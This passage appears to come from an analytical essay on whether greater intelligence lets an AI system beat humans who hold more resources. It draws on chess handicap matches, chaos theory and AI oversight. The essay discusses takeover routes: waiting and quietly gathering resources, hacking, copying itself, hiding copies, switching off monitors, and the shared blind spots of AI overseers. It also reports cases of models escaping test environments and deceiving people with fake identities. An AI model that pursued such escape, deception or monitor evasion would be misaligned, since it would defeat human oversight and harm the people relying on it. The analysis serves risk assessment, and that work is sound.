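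The weaknesses people have exploited so far were consistent. KataGo misjudged rings of stones in game after game, which is why a person could learn to beat it this way. If it had instead made an equally serious mistake at a random point in one game out of a hundred, its opponents would have won a few more games, but nobody could have written a guide to beating it. People can exploit a consistent error in how a system pursues its goal, but a consistent error in the goal itself can make the system work against them.

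A system can therefore be efficient and still make unpredictable errors, because efficiency rules out only the mistakes that an observer can systematically predict. An observer might know that a system errs on one step in a thousand and still be unable to suggest a better plan than the one it is following. But if the system neglects an obvious and easy check, people could foresee that omission and perhaps exploit it.

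An error that spoils an AI system's plan may also do harm. If a system running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve, the mistake may well disrupt the system's plan, but that does not make the people living next to the plant any safer.

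## How large a handicap can superior skill overcome?

People with far more resources than a more intelligent system might be able to beat it without waiting for it to make a mistake. Chess players can measure this trade-off between skill and resources by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player starts with a piece missing. The results bear on step 4 of the argument, the claim that an advantage in ability would lead to an advantage in real outcomes.

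Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or a bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. The king doesn't count, because losing it ends the game. Each side therefore starts with 39 points. A player who gives queen odds starts with 30, so the opponent has 30% more.

The standard piece values are a poor guide early in the game. Publishable Stuff (2015), a statistics blog, analysed a large database of games and found that an extra piece predicts victory more strongly later in the game. Its predictive value comes close to the standard one only around moves 50 to 60. One reason is that equal trades help the side that is ahead. At queen odds, the stronger side in material starts with a 30% lead in points. If both players then lose all their bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50%.

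### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap he needed to beat Stockfish 14, and described the results in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. His rating was about 1,100, according to an online calculator, and Stockfish's was about 3,549. The Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces. He thought his true chance was probably even lower, and that his best hope would be to stumble on a bug in the program.

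| Stockfish's missing pieces | Points, titotal v Stockfish | titotal's wins | Value of the handicap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 v 30 | 9 of 10 games | 2,800 |
| Two bishops | 39 v 33 | 2 of 4 games | 2,450 |
| Rook | 39 v 34 | 1 of about 50 games | 1,800 |

The last column shows how many more rating points titotal would have needed to do as well with equal pieces, calculated with the Elo formula.

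Against Stockfish, titotal checked for obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could, which increased his relative lead and left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. Rook odds were far harder than two-bishop odds, although the two handicaps differ by only one point of material. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. By the time he could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead.

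titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence cannot overcome. He was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. Miles saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because the amateur should simply expect to lose. titotal answered that the same reasoning would have predicted an easy win for Stockfish without its queen. It did mislead one commenter, who had given him a 1% chance at queen odds.

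### Why Stockfish was a poor test

Several commenters objected that Stockfish's developers had never prepared it for this kind of game. It had little or no practice in starting a queen down, and it assumes that its opponent will play as well as it does. That assumption works well in an even game, but in a losing position every line looks lost, so Stockfish picks the one that holds out longest. It won't risk a trap that a strong player would see through, even when its opponent would probably fall into it. One commenter found that in lost endgames its king often runs away to delay checkmate, which makes the win easier because the king is no longer there to defend.

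In the discussion under Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), a contributor described how the early chess program Kaissa let its opponent take a rook for nothing, to prevent a checkmate that the opponent might have missed.

Strong human players know how to win with a large handicap. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who was ranked second in the world in 2025, once reached a rating of 2,500 on the website Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen in every game. To win from such a position, a player has to keep the game complicated and guess which mistakes the opponent is likely to make.

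### Training a program to play from behind

The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) set out to teach a program this skill. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes Leela assume that its opponent is weaker and avoid exchanges. This worked well enough with one knight missing, but Leela's play got worse as the handicap grew. Missing bishops caused particular trouble because the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence", according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024).

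The developers then retrained the network using games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The choice of opponent matters because every move from a lost position loses against a perfect player, so the results cannot teach the network to prefer one move to another. When the opponent makes human mistakes, some moves lead to wins much more often than others, and the network learns to choose those.

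Leela plays quickly in these games, so the time limits below mainly affect the human. Blitz allows each player a few minutes for the whole game, and bullet even less.

| Handicap | Leela's opponent | Time limit | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Won 14–2 |
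| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second | Lost 14–20 |

Another program, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier result at knight odds against grandmasters in games as long as Lenderman's. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

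Nakamura's 14–2 defeat, which The Spectator also reported, was a good result by human standards. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the handicapped versions of Leela, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura won the first game. He had planned to play only three but played sixteen, hoping for a second win, which he didn't get. Nakamura expected rook odds to make much more difference than they did, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

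The Jerusalem games, played on 29 November 2025, are the best evidence about what happens when people have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a field ranging from strong club players to two international masters (the title just below grandmaster). They played for prize money, so they had reason to take the games seriously. Leela played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card and still scored 71% without one of its rooks. The players' average rating was 2,166, so by the Elo formula Leela performed like a player rated about 2,320.

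In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then added one second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games before Xiong won the prize. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that practice against the version without a queen had helped. A second challenge followed, with Leela missing both knights.

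### The exchange rate between skill and resources

Results like these make it possible to say roughly how many rating points a piece is worth. Leela Chess Zero put the rate at about 70 rating points for each point of material. The record of Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, suggests a higher one. Benjamin played a large number of games at ten minutes plus three seconds per move, and Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, gives the scores:

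| Leela's missing piece | Benjamin's score | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 94% | 480 points above Leela |
| Rook | 28% | 160 points below |
| Knight | 10% | 370 points below |

Going from knight odds to queen odds was worth about 850 rating points to Benjamin, or about 140 for each of the six extra points of material. These figures are approximate because Benjamin was often short of time and Leela used different networks for different handicaps.

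The rate also depends on how good the weaker player is. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman of which pairs of players would have an even game at knight odds:

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Value of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman thought starting with an extra knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters.

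These estimates conflict with titotal's results. If a knight is worth about 300 rating points to a player at his level, two bishops can't be worth 2,450. Most likely, Stockfish's rating greatly overstated its ability at this task. The rating came from games with equal pieces, mostly against other programs, whereas in titotal's games Stockfish started from a lost position against an amateur. Any general measure of an AI system's intelligence would have the same problem.

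Beating Leela takes considerable skill, even with an advantage. The chess website Lichess scores a player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. They seldom made an obvious blunder, but Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually overlooked something.

Even a near-beginner can beat Leela if the handicap is large enough. In the discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025), a commenter who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess described playing Leela when it started without its bishops and knights, a 12-point disadvantage. The commenter won after about nine attempts by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that each was easy to check for danger. The same person had given up playing against Leela after several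 defeats when it was missing only its queen.

Players who would settle for a draw can also try to block the board. Pablo Restrepo, a member of the forum where Kaufman posts, drew 5 of 14 games against Leela at rook odds and lost the rest. In several of the draws, he blocked the board with pawns and then moved his king back and forth while Leela tried to break through. Leela also tends to accept a draw by repetition when it is far behind. Like anyone who confines a contest to a domain they understand, Restrepo left his opponent fewer ways to use its skill, but he also gave up most of his own chances to win with the extra rook.

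### What thinking time is worth

In the discussion under Kaufman's *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove little because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that strong players are hard to recruit for long games and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

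At rook odds, Leela performed at about 2,900 in blitz against players from the world's top 50 and at about 2,320 in Jerusalem, a drop of nearly 600 points. Kaufman estimates that tripling a strong player's time is worth about 200 points. Nakamura's score at knight odds corresponds to a deficit of about 340 points, so tripling his time would probably not have been enough for an even match.

Extra time helps the side with more pieces because that side has the easier job. Benjamin agreed to play a match at knight odds with an hour per game instead of 90 minutes. He explained that many moves win from such a position, so the player with the extra knight mostly has to check that he hasn't overlooked anything. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone who can beat Leela at knight odds in a slow game has some "fair time control" at which the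 match would be even.

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that in slow chess a human would need a rating of about 2,400 to play Leela evenly at rook odds, and about 2,600 at knight odds. So most chess players would lose to Leela even if they had plenty of time and started a rook ahead.

### Both sides guessed wrong

For decades chess players thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any program in a slow game. Ten years ago the best program was about level with ordinary grandmasters at knight odds in blitz. Kaufman recalled in 2025 that anyone who had suggested then that a program might one day give grandmasters queen odds would have been "taken as a joke". By December 2025 a player needed to be close to international master strength to break even at queen odds in blitz.

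Some commenters on titotal's post had predicted this. One proposed training a program on the huge record of online games so that it would learn to trick people, and Leela's developers did something similar about a year later. A later reviewer concluded that Leela had severely undermined the post's main result.

That is true of the numbers but not of titotal's general point. Some handicaps are still too large for any chess program to overcome, and Leela's defeats show roughly where that limit lies for different players. But people who had tested the strongest program of 2023 would have set the safe margin much too low, because they were measuring what that program did and not what someone could train a program to do. Leela may still improve. Gillen points out that it was trained on an average of many human players and could in principle study its opponent's past games. Gillen also thinks the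 published statistics somewhat overstate Leela's success, since people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing carry on.

### From the chessboard to the world

titotal admitted that his games say very little about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with an advanced AI. He thought it would have to be much more than 30% more people, since generals have often won battles when badly outnumbered. He also listed several ways in which the real world should favour the more intelligent side. It contains secrets, far more possible strategies, new technology and the chance to persuade people to change sides.

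The last of these undermines the idea of counting resources at all. A chess player's pieces go where the player puts them, but humanity's armies, computers and power stations answer to many people, who may disagree about whether there is a threat. One commenter pointed out that owning something matters less in a conflict than controlling it, and that an AI system might take over many computers by hacking. Another added that an opponent can also attack people's ability to organise, as if a chess player thought less clearly with every piece that left its proper square.

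Chess also requires the faster side to wait its turn. An AI system that could act many times before people responded would take away their thinking time, which in Jerusalem was worth hundreds of rating points.

Commenters disagreed about whether intelligence matters more in real life than in chess. One argued that it does, since a bigger and more open game has more good moves for a clever player to find. Another replied that much of the world is too chaotic for cleverness to help, and that even someone far more intelligent than a meteorologist could hardly predict the weather on a particular day next year. A third noted that an AI can only use information that exists and that it can get, and it might not be able to get the positions of nuclear submarines, for example. Leela never has this problem because both players can see the whole board. Secrets could therefore help people too, although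 titotal assumed they would help only the smarter side.

People's greatest advantage is physical. An AI system runs on machines that people power and repair, and titotal remarked that it would be hard to "outthink a missile" on its way to the data centre. If people discovered a hostile system early and acted together, its handicap could be far larger than playing chess without a queen.

The strongest reply in the discussion was that a clever system would wait, as Yudkowsky also expects. Unlike a chess player giving odds, it could make allies and quietly gather resources until the handicap was gone. The commenter who made this point thought military strength would matter only in a narrow range of cases, because people could switch the system off if they noticed the problem in the laboratory, and if it had already escaped, it would have hidden copies of itself.

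Another commenter answered that the AI systems of 2023 were already inside that range. They talked to the public all day, yet neither they nor any outsiders they might recruit could access their *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Escape would have been difficult but not impossible, like winning at chess from a rook down. On this view, people's most valuable resources are those that keep a system from escaping, because after an escape people could no longer be sure how large its handicap was.

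## Does greater intelligence bring control?

Greater intelligence leads to control only if an AI system has the *ability* to find a plan that works, a *motive* to carry it out, and the *opportunity*, meaning access to the machines, money or people it needs. A chess program that gives odds still starts with most of its pieces, and its developers have designed it to try to win, whereas an AI system in conflict with people would have to obtain its own resources. Step 4 of the argument claims that an advantage in ability would carry over into real outcomes. This step assumes the conflict, so it can fail for lack of ability or opportunity, while doubts about motive count against step 3.

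### Gorillas, dodos and babies

The best-known support for step 4 is a comparison with other species, which Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their strength has not helped them. People can also harm gorillas without hating them, for example by cutting down their forests.

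Yudkowsky and Soares think that people tell themselves stories in which AI has a fatal flaw that makes the fight even. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare these stories to films that the dodos of Mauritius might have made about human invaders. In the films, the humans have guns and steel, but their large brains fill them with such existential angst that they freeze at the last minute, and the dodos peck them to death. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an army without machine guns sometimes beats an army with them, but say this happens much less often in life than in fiction.

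Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, draws a general rule from such cases. *Hinton吹哨了：AI已经有意识* (听雨, 2026) presents the rule as follows: nature and history contain almost no examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one for long. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes his conclusion that people will not keep control of AI by "just outthinking them so they can't escape".

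Hinton's exception is a mother and her baby. The baby gets its far more intelligent mother out of bed several times a night because she cares what happens to it. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 he questioned whether such instincts would last in a system that could rewrite its own code.

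The exception depends on motive, because the mother has the ability and opportunity to ignore her baby but does not want to. The baby's control is also limited, since she will not hand over scissors just because the baby screams for them. People in the baby's position might therefore be safe even though they are not in control.

### Would a capable system want control?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Russell, thinks that fears of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On this view, a machine could be brilliant and have no wish to overthrow anyone. Yann LeCun makes the same kind of objection in his remark about self-preservation. Both men question whether an AI would want to take control, without disputing its ability to do so.

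Russell's reply about the off switch also applies here. Resources and knowledge are useful for almost any objective, so a machine might pursue them without any desire for power. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's stronger claim that an AI system could derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody involved had bad intentions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agrees that it might understand this. But the problems would not count against the plan unless the program's objective included them. Greater skill does not by itself change an objective, just as becoming a better driver does not lead a self-driving car to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

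In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around all day playing World of Warcraft. Intelligence clearly does not guarantee ambition, but companies train AI agents to finish tasks, and nobody would pay for an idle one. Egan reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the agents were "just trying to complete their goals". If that is right, they escaped without any alpha-male psychology.

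Breaking out of a test is a long way from trying to rule the world, and an argument from subgoals does not establish how far a system would go. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes this point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) with an example from her own life. She would like some good romance. Taking over the universe would help with that if it took no effort, but it would take so much that the idea is laughable. She also notes that someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them should not spend the time accumulating resources.

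Her point can be put as a condition. Suppose that a goal is worth V to a system, that seizing control would raise its chance of reaching the goal from p to q, and that the attempt would cost C, including the risk of failure. The attempt is worthwhile only if

(q − p) × V > C

C is enormous for nearly every human goal. It might be much lower for a system far more capable than people, so a lack of motive that kept people safe from a weak system could disappear as the intelligence gap grew. C is also low from the start for some kinds of control. Switching off a monitoring program is much easier than conquering a country, so the subgoal argument is more convincing for small seizures of control than for large ones.

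### Cats, emus and gnats

Cegłowski's other examples concern ability and opportunity. He asked how Stephen Hawking, the almost completely paralysed physicist, would have got a cat into a carrier. Hawking could have studied feline behaviour for years and still not talked the cat into it. The objection concerns opportunity because a new AI system would also have no body and could act only by talking. Cegłowski then replaced Hawking with Einstein, who was burly. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his intelligence would have been little use in a physical struggle.

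The cat can stop Hawking from putting it in the carrier only because the contest is so short. He could have asked someone else to do it. Over a cat's lifetime, people decide where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens. An AI system without hands could also ask or pay somebody to help, and people understand offers much better than cats do.

Cegłowski's emus are a better case, because they faced a group of armed people. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered whenever the soldiers approached, and the soldiers gave up. Intelligence and firepower together were not enough, so the example challenges the claim that greater intelligence brings the ability to control. But all the emus gained was that they could keep troubling farmers. They had no say in what Australians did with the land, and Australia could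 have tried much harder if it had cared more about the result.

Grace adds that elephants have not beaten gnats in any sense and do not rule them. But elephants and gnats seldom want the same thing, so their coexistence is weak evidence of what happens in a conflict. It does count against the belief that intelligence brings control even when nobody seeks it.

The examples of gorillas and dodos can show that an intelligence gap is sometimes decisive, but not how wide it must be, because nobody has a scale for comparing the gap between a dodo and a sailor with the gap between a person and some future AI system. The cases also differ in an important way, because people design and train AI systems and supply what they need to run, while gorillas did nothing equivalent for humans. Learning how control varies with the size of the gap would require many cases with gaps of different sizes, and the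 only large supply of these comes from comparing people with each other.

### Do the cleverest people hold power?

Among people, Hinton's rule often fails. Managers direct engineers who are cleverer than they are, and ministers direct scientists. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians score only somewhat above average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not especially powerful. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and Grace knows of no reason to think that intelligence must eventually outweigh them. She questions how much power greater intelligence gives one side when the other has more of everything else.

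In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give figures from Sweden, where the army tested men's cognitive ability. The third column below is based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of men scoring lower | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
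| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 66% | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 73% | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 80% | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 76% | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 82% | 568 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 84% | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 88% | 640 |

About one Swedish man in five scored at least as well as the average head of a large company. Barak and Edelman argue that if handling information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

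The figures show that intelligence is not what mainly separates leaders from other successful people. It may still help leaders, since chief executives' scores rise with company size. Selection also differs, because medical schools choose students by examination while shareholders and voters look for other qualities. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would produce the same pattern.

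Extra ability still helps in intellectual work, even at the top of the human range. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a study that followed exceptionally talented young Americans for decades. About 1% of the general population hold a patent. Among people in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of those whose ability was one in ten thousand. But inventing is different from governing, and many inventors work for people who scored lower on ability tests.

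Grace doubts that people are too similar for such comparisons to tell us much, because about 2,000 rating points separate the best human chess players from the worst. A gap of that size decides practically every game. In society, large differences in ability decide much less, because people start with unequal resources and can call on others for help. None of this evidence covers a mind outside the human range, so extending it to a superintelligence would be as speculative as extending the lesson of the dodos.

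### Why nobody can see very far ahead

Another objection to ability applies however intelligent the system is. To control events, a system has to foresee what its actions will lead to, and some events are impossible to foresee for long. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement is wrong by e at the start and the error doubles every d days, a forecast for t days ahead will be wrong by

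e × 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens after d × log₂(E/e) days.

Suppose that errors in temperature double every day, and that a forecast is worthless once it is wrong by 10 degrees. Thermometers accurate to a hundredth of a degree then allow a forecast of about 10 days. Every extra day requires thermometers twice as accurate, so a 20-day forecast requires them to be a thousand times as accurate, and a 30-day forecast a million times. A more intelligent forecaster could design better thermometers and make better use of the readings, but the errors would still double every day.

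Real weather is more complicated, but AI Impacts reports a similar limit. After about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on the local climate record. Ganguly (2025) treats such prediction horizons as a limit on any algorithmic intelligence, because all observations have finite precision.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example whose rules are simple and completely known. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, which each have a radius R of 2 cm and are at least L = 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance b.

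1. The ball hits the disc at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least b/R.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, to at least 2b/R.
3. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disc, its path is off by at least 2Lb/R, which is 5b.

After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit or miss. Quantum physics prevents anyone from launching the ball with an error much smaller than an atom's width.

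People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts notes that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, with errors growing so fast that prediction fails in less than a second. Even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original in whatever respects the brain is chaotic. That would prevent an AI from finding the perfect sentence to manipulate someone by testing thousands on a simulation of that person.

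### Steering without a long forecast

Chaos makes it absurd to imagine a superintelligent system conquering the world by making a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that only the system can foresee. But a system can control something without predicting it far in advance.

Good pinball players, Heninger writes, catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. A commenter on LessWrong's *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the unpredictability of a table without a player doesn't show how skilful a player could become. The commenter is right that this unpredictability doesn't limit how high a player can score. It limits someone who launches the ball once and then watches, but a player with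 flippers can make a new forecast after every catch.

The same is true of the doubling example. If someone could measure the temperature every day and push it back to within a hundredth of a degree of its target, the error would never grow beyond two hundredths. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the physical example of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). Its swings are chaotic, but a fast enough vibration makes it stand upright. The post also argues that chaos doesn't make planning useless, because people have achieved a great deal despite it.

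*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* compares an AI system to an expert at a game. The expert cannot work out a winning sequence of moves at the start, but can respond to each new position better than a novice. Similarly, a good salesperson persuades by adjusting to what the customer says, without simulating the customer's brain.

A system can steer by feedback only if it can observe what is happening and respond soon enough and with enough force. Someone who could track a hurricane perfectly would still have no way to turn it. The reply therefore depends on the system having plenty of opportunity to observe and act. People could restrict what it can see and how often it can act, and each correction it makes gives them another chance to notice what it is doing. But if the system reacts faster than they do, it will gain more from feedback than they will.

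Some evidence also suggests that people are not close to the limits of prediction. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted world events more accurately 300 days ahead than other participants did 100 days ahead. They also outperformed professional analysts with access to classified information. If errors in politics grew as they do in pinball, forecasting three times as far ahead would have required enormously greater precision. These forecasters mostly thought more carefully about public facts, and an AI system might well improve on them. However, an earlier study by Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

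Barak and Edelman build a wider argument on limits of this kind. They argue that a superior mind has a large advantage in pursuing short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that engineers can test before anyone builds it. For long-term goals, such as a company's ten-year strategy, the world is so unpredictable that a sophisticated strategy does hardly better than a good rule of thumb. They therefore doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. The AI's strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of possible replies can justify. A board of directors could not check such a plan, and in a chaotic world it would probably fail anyway. Since seizing power is a long-term goal, they expect people with short-term AI tools to be able to compete with a hostile system.

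AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown the gap to be smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero. Intelligence also helps with finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them, which is difficult. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that a hostile system needs only one elaborate plan that works, while they have to show that all such plans fail. Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be hard to train for, because the useful signal from a final success or failure may shrink exponentially with the number of steps. AI agents have since progressed to week-long software tasks, but these are still far short of a strategy lasting years.

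The weakest point in their argument is the assumption that taking control is one long task. A system might take control through a series of short tasks, such as breaking into a computer, copying itself and earning some money, each of which succeeds or fails within days. Barak and Edelman list hacking among the skills at which AI will surpass people. A system no better than a human chief executive at ten-year strategy could still do a lot of damage this way, although it would need to remain unnoticed between steps.

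### Intelligence and power

Grace's most important objection is that human power never came from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because many generations passed on what they learned, and because banks, shops and communications let strangers work together. Likewise, the sailors who met the dodos had guns and ships because other people had invented and built them.

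It follows that a system somewhat smarter than any one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. Corporations also give reason to doubt that superior ability brings total control. They pursue goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can, but people usually keep them within bounds. Grace acknowledges that this may be because corporations consist of people.

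She does not think that the point about culture favours people overall. An AI system can read most of what humanity has written, and would probably be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with other systems. Large numbers of copies could form something like a society. But such a system would have no position in human society. It would have no property, vote or legal rights, and its wages would go to its owner. These are limits on opportunity, and people can decide how strict to make them.

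Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that we should worry about power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. People today are biologically much like people who lived before modern technology, but better knowledge and tools, including AI, give them far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance plays a large part in both. The success at raising donations that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is some evidence against the second prediction, although giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests.

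The distinction is sound, but it protects people only if intelligence is a poor way to acquire power, which is disputed. In the discussion under an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, the article's author argued that the physical world would slow a superintelligence down, since a million AI engineers could design a rocket quickly but somebody would still have to build and test it. Critics replied that builders get new skyscrapers right the first time because they can draw on past data and good models. Both sides are right about their own examples, so how much testing slows a system down depends on how new its plan is. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that any intelligence needs energy, and therefore something like power stations and power lines.

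The newsletter's author also thought that an AI system would be bad at recruiting helpers, because people trust friends and faces, and it would start with neither. The author expected a company to warn its staff if a stranger began asking them oddly specific questions. A reader questioned whether large organisations had proved that good at resisting fraudulent emails. Later events give this doubt some support. Egan reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

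An AI system can obtain some opportunities by deception or hacking, but people grant many others willingly, as Andon Labs did when it gave its agent Luna a shop, a budget and a human assistant. Owners would have reason to give a more capable system more money and staff, as long as it seemed to be on their side. Any plan to keep AI systems away from power therefore depends on companies refusing them access just as granting it becomes most profitable.

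## Would people have AI help and early warnings?

A company deciding how far to trust a powerful AI system could use other AI systems to watch it, and might already have seen weaker systems misbehave. These possibilities lead to two replies to the intelligence-gap argument, which people can make even if they accept that the gap between people and AI may become very wide. One is that the relevant gap is between the dangerous system and people who have AI helpers. The other is that weaker systems would try to take control and fail first, which would give people time to prepare.

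### What a helper can do

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that people will need "powerful, aligned AI for defense", partly to protect against rogue agents in real time, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Chess gives an idea of how much a helper could improve a person's chances. If titotal had played Stockfish by copying another program's moves, his own rating wouldn't have mattered. With equal pieces, the Elo formula would have given him an expected score of 36% if that program was rated 100 points below Stockfish, or 9% if it was rated 400 points below. With an extra knight as well, he would probably have been the favourite.

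But he would have had to trust the program, because an amateur often can't tell a brilliant move from a losing one. If the program were working toward a Stockfish win, it could give him good advice for thirty moves and then recommend a losing one.

People don't need to trust an AI as much when its answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. A simple program can also check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if a far more capable system wrote it. Most plans in a conflict are harder to check than a proof. People may have to carry out a ten-year strategy to find out whether it works, and by then any harm may be irreversible.

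AI helpers can also be too far behind the AI they oversee. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the measured success of oversight falls as the gap between the two widens. A single generation of models can make a large difference. For example, a defender who had tested the Zero Energy network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have wrongly thought it safe from GPT-6 Astra.

Adding more helpers doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same flaws. Suppose that one helper misses 28% of a hostile system's dangerous actions. If every helper's misses are independent, a few more will catch nearly everything. But suppose instead that 10% of the actions fall into a blind spot common to all the helpers, and that each helper independently misses a fifth of the rest. One helper again misses 28%, but a group now does much worse:

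| Number of helpers | Actions that all miss, independent flaws | Actions that all miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 10.0% |

Claudius and its boss, Seymour Cash, shared blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. Helpers from different developers would probably share fewer, although developers train their models on much of the same text. A flaw in the helpers' aims would be worse than a blind spot, since the helpers might then side with the system they were watching.

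### Large numbers of ordinary minds

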